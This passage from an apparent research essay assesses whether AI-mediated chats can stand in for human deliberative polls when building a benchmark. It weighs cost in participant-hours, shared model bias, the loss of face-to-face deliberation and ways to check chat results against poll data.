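Each conversation covered an average of 5.4 proposals, so 100 people talking for ten minutes would spend about three participant-hours per proposal. That is far below the 25 in the running example, but most of the reduction comes from discussing several proposals at once. The large events on the Stanford platform also did this and used only four to six participant-hours per proposal. Chats have a bigger advantage in logistics, because people can take part whenever they like and nobody has to fill a room.

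Separate chats also avoid the problem of everyone in a room converging on similar answers, because participants don't influence each other. However, they all talk to the same model. If it leaves out an argument or leans one way, that affects all 100 people, and recruiting more won't help. Using several models would reduce this risk only if they leaned in different directions, and the similar effects of the six models give little reason to expect that. A benchmark builder would also have to avoid models from the same family as one being tested.

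People in a chat also miss part of what deliberation should provide. They encounter opposing arguments without meeting anyone who holds them, and nobody in the conversation will have to live with the policy. A benchmark builder who values deliberation because it brings people with different interests face to face could not call the result a deliberated verdict, even if the numbers were close to those from a human group.

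The published correlation doesn't show how close the opinion shifts in the chats were to those in the polls. Chats could move opinion in the right direction on most proposals but by far too much or too little. Hewitt and colleagues have released their data, so a builder could check whether the chats predict the shifts in the polls better than assuming no change would. If so, chats could at least help choose which items to send to rooms. Having 20 people chat about each group of five related items for ten minutes would take about 3,300 participant-hours for the whole benchmark. The builder could then hold full discussions on the items where opinion had moved most and on a random sample of the others.
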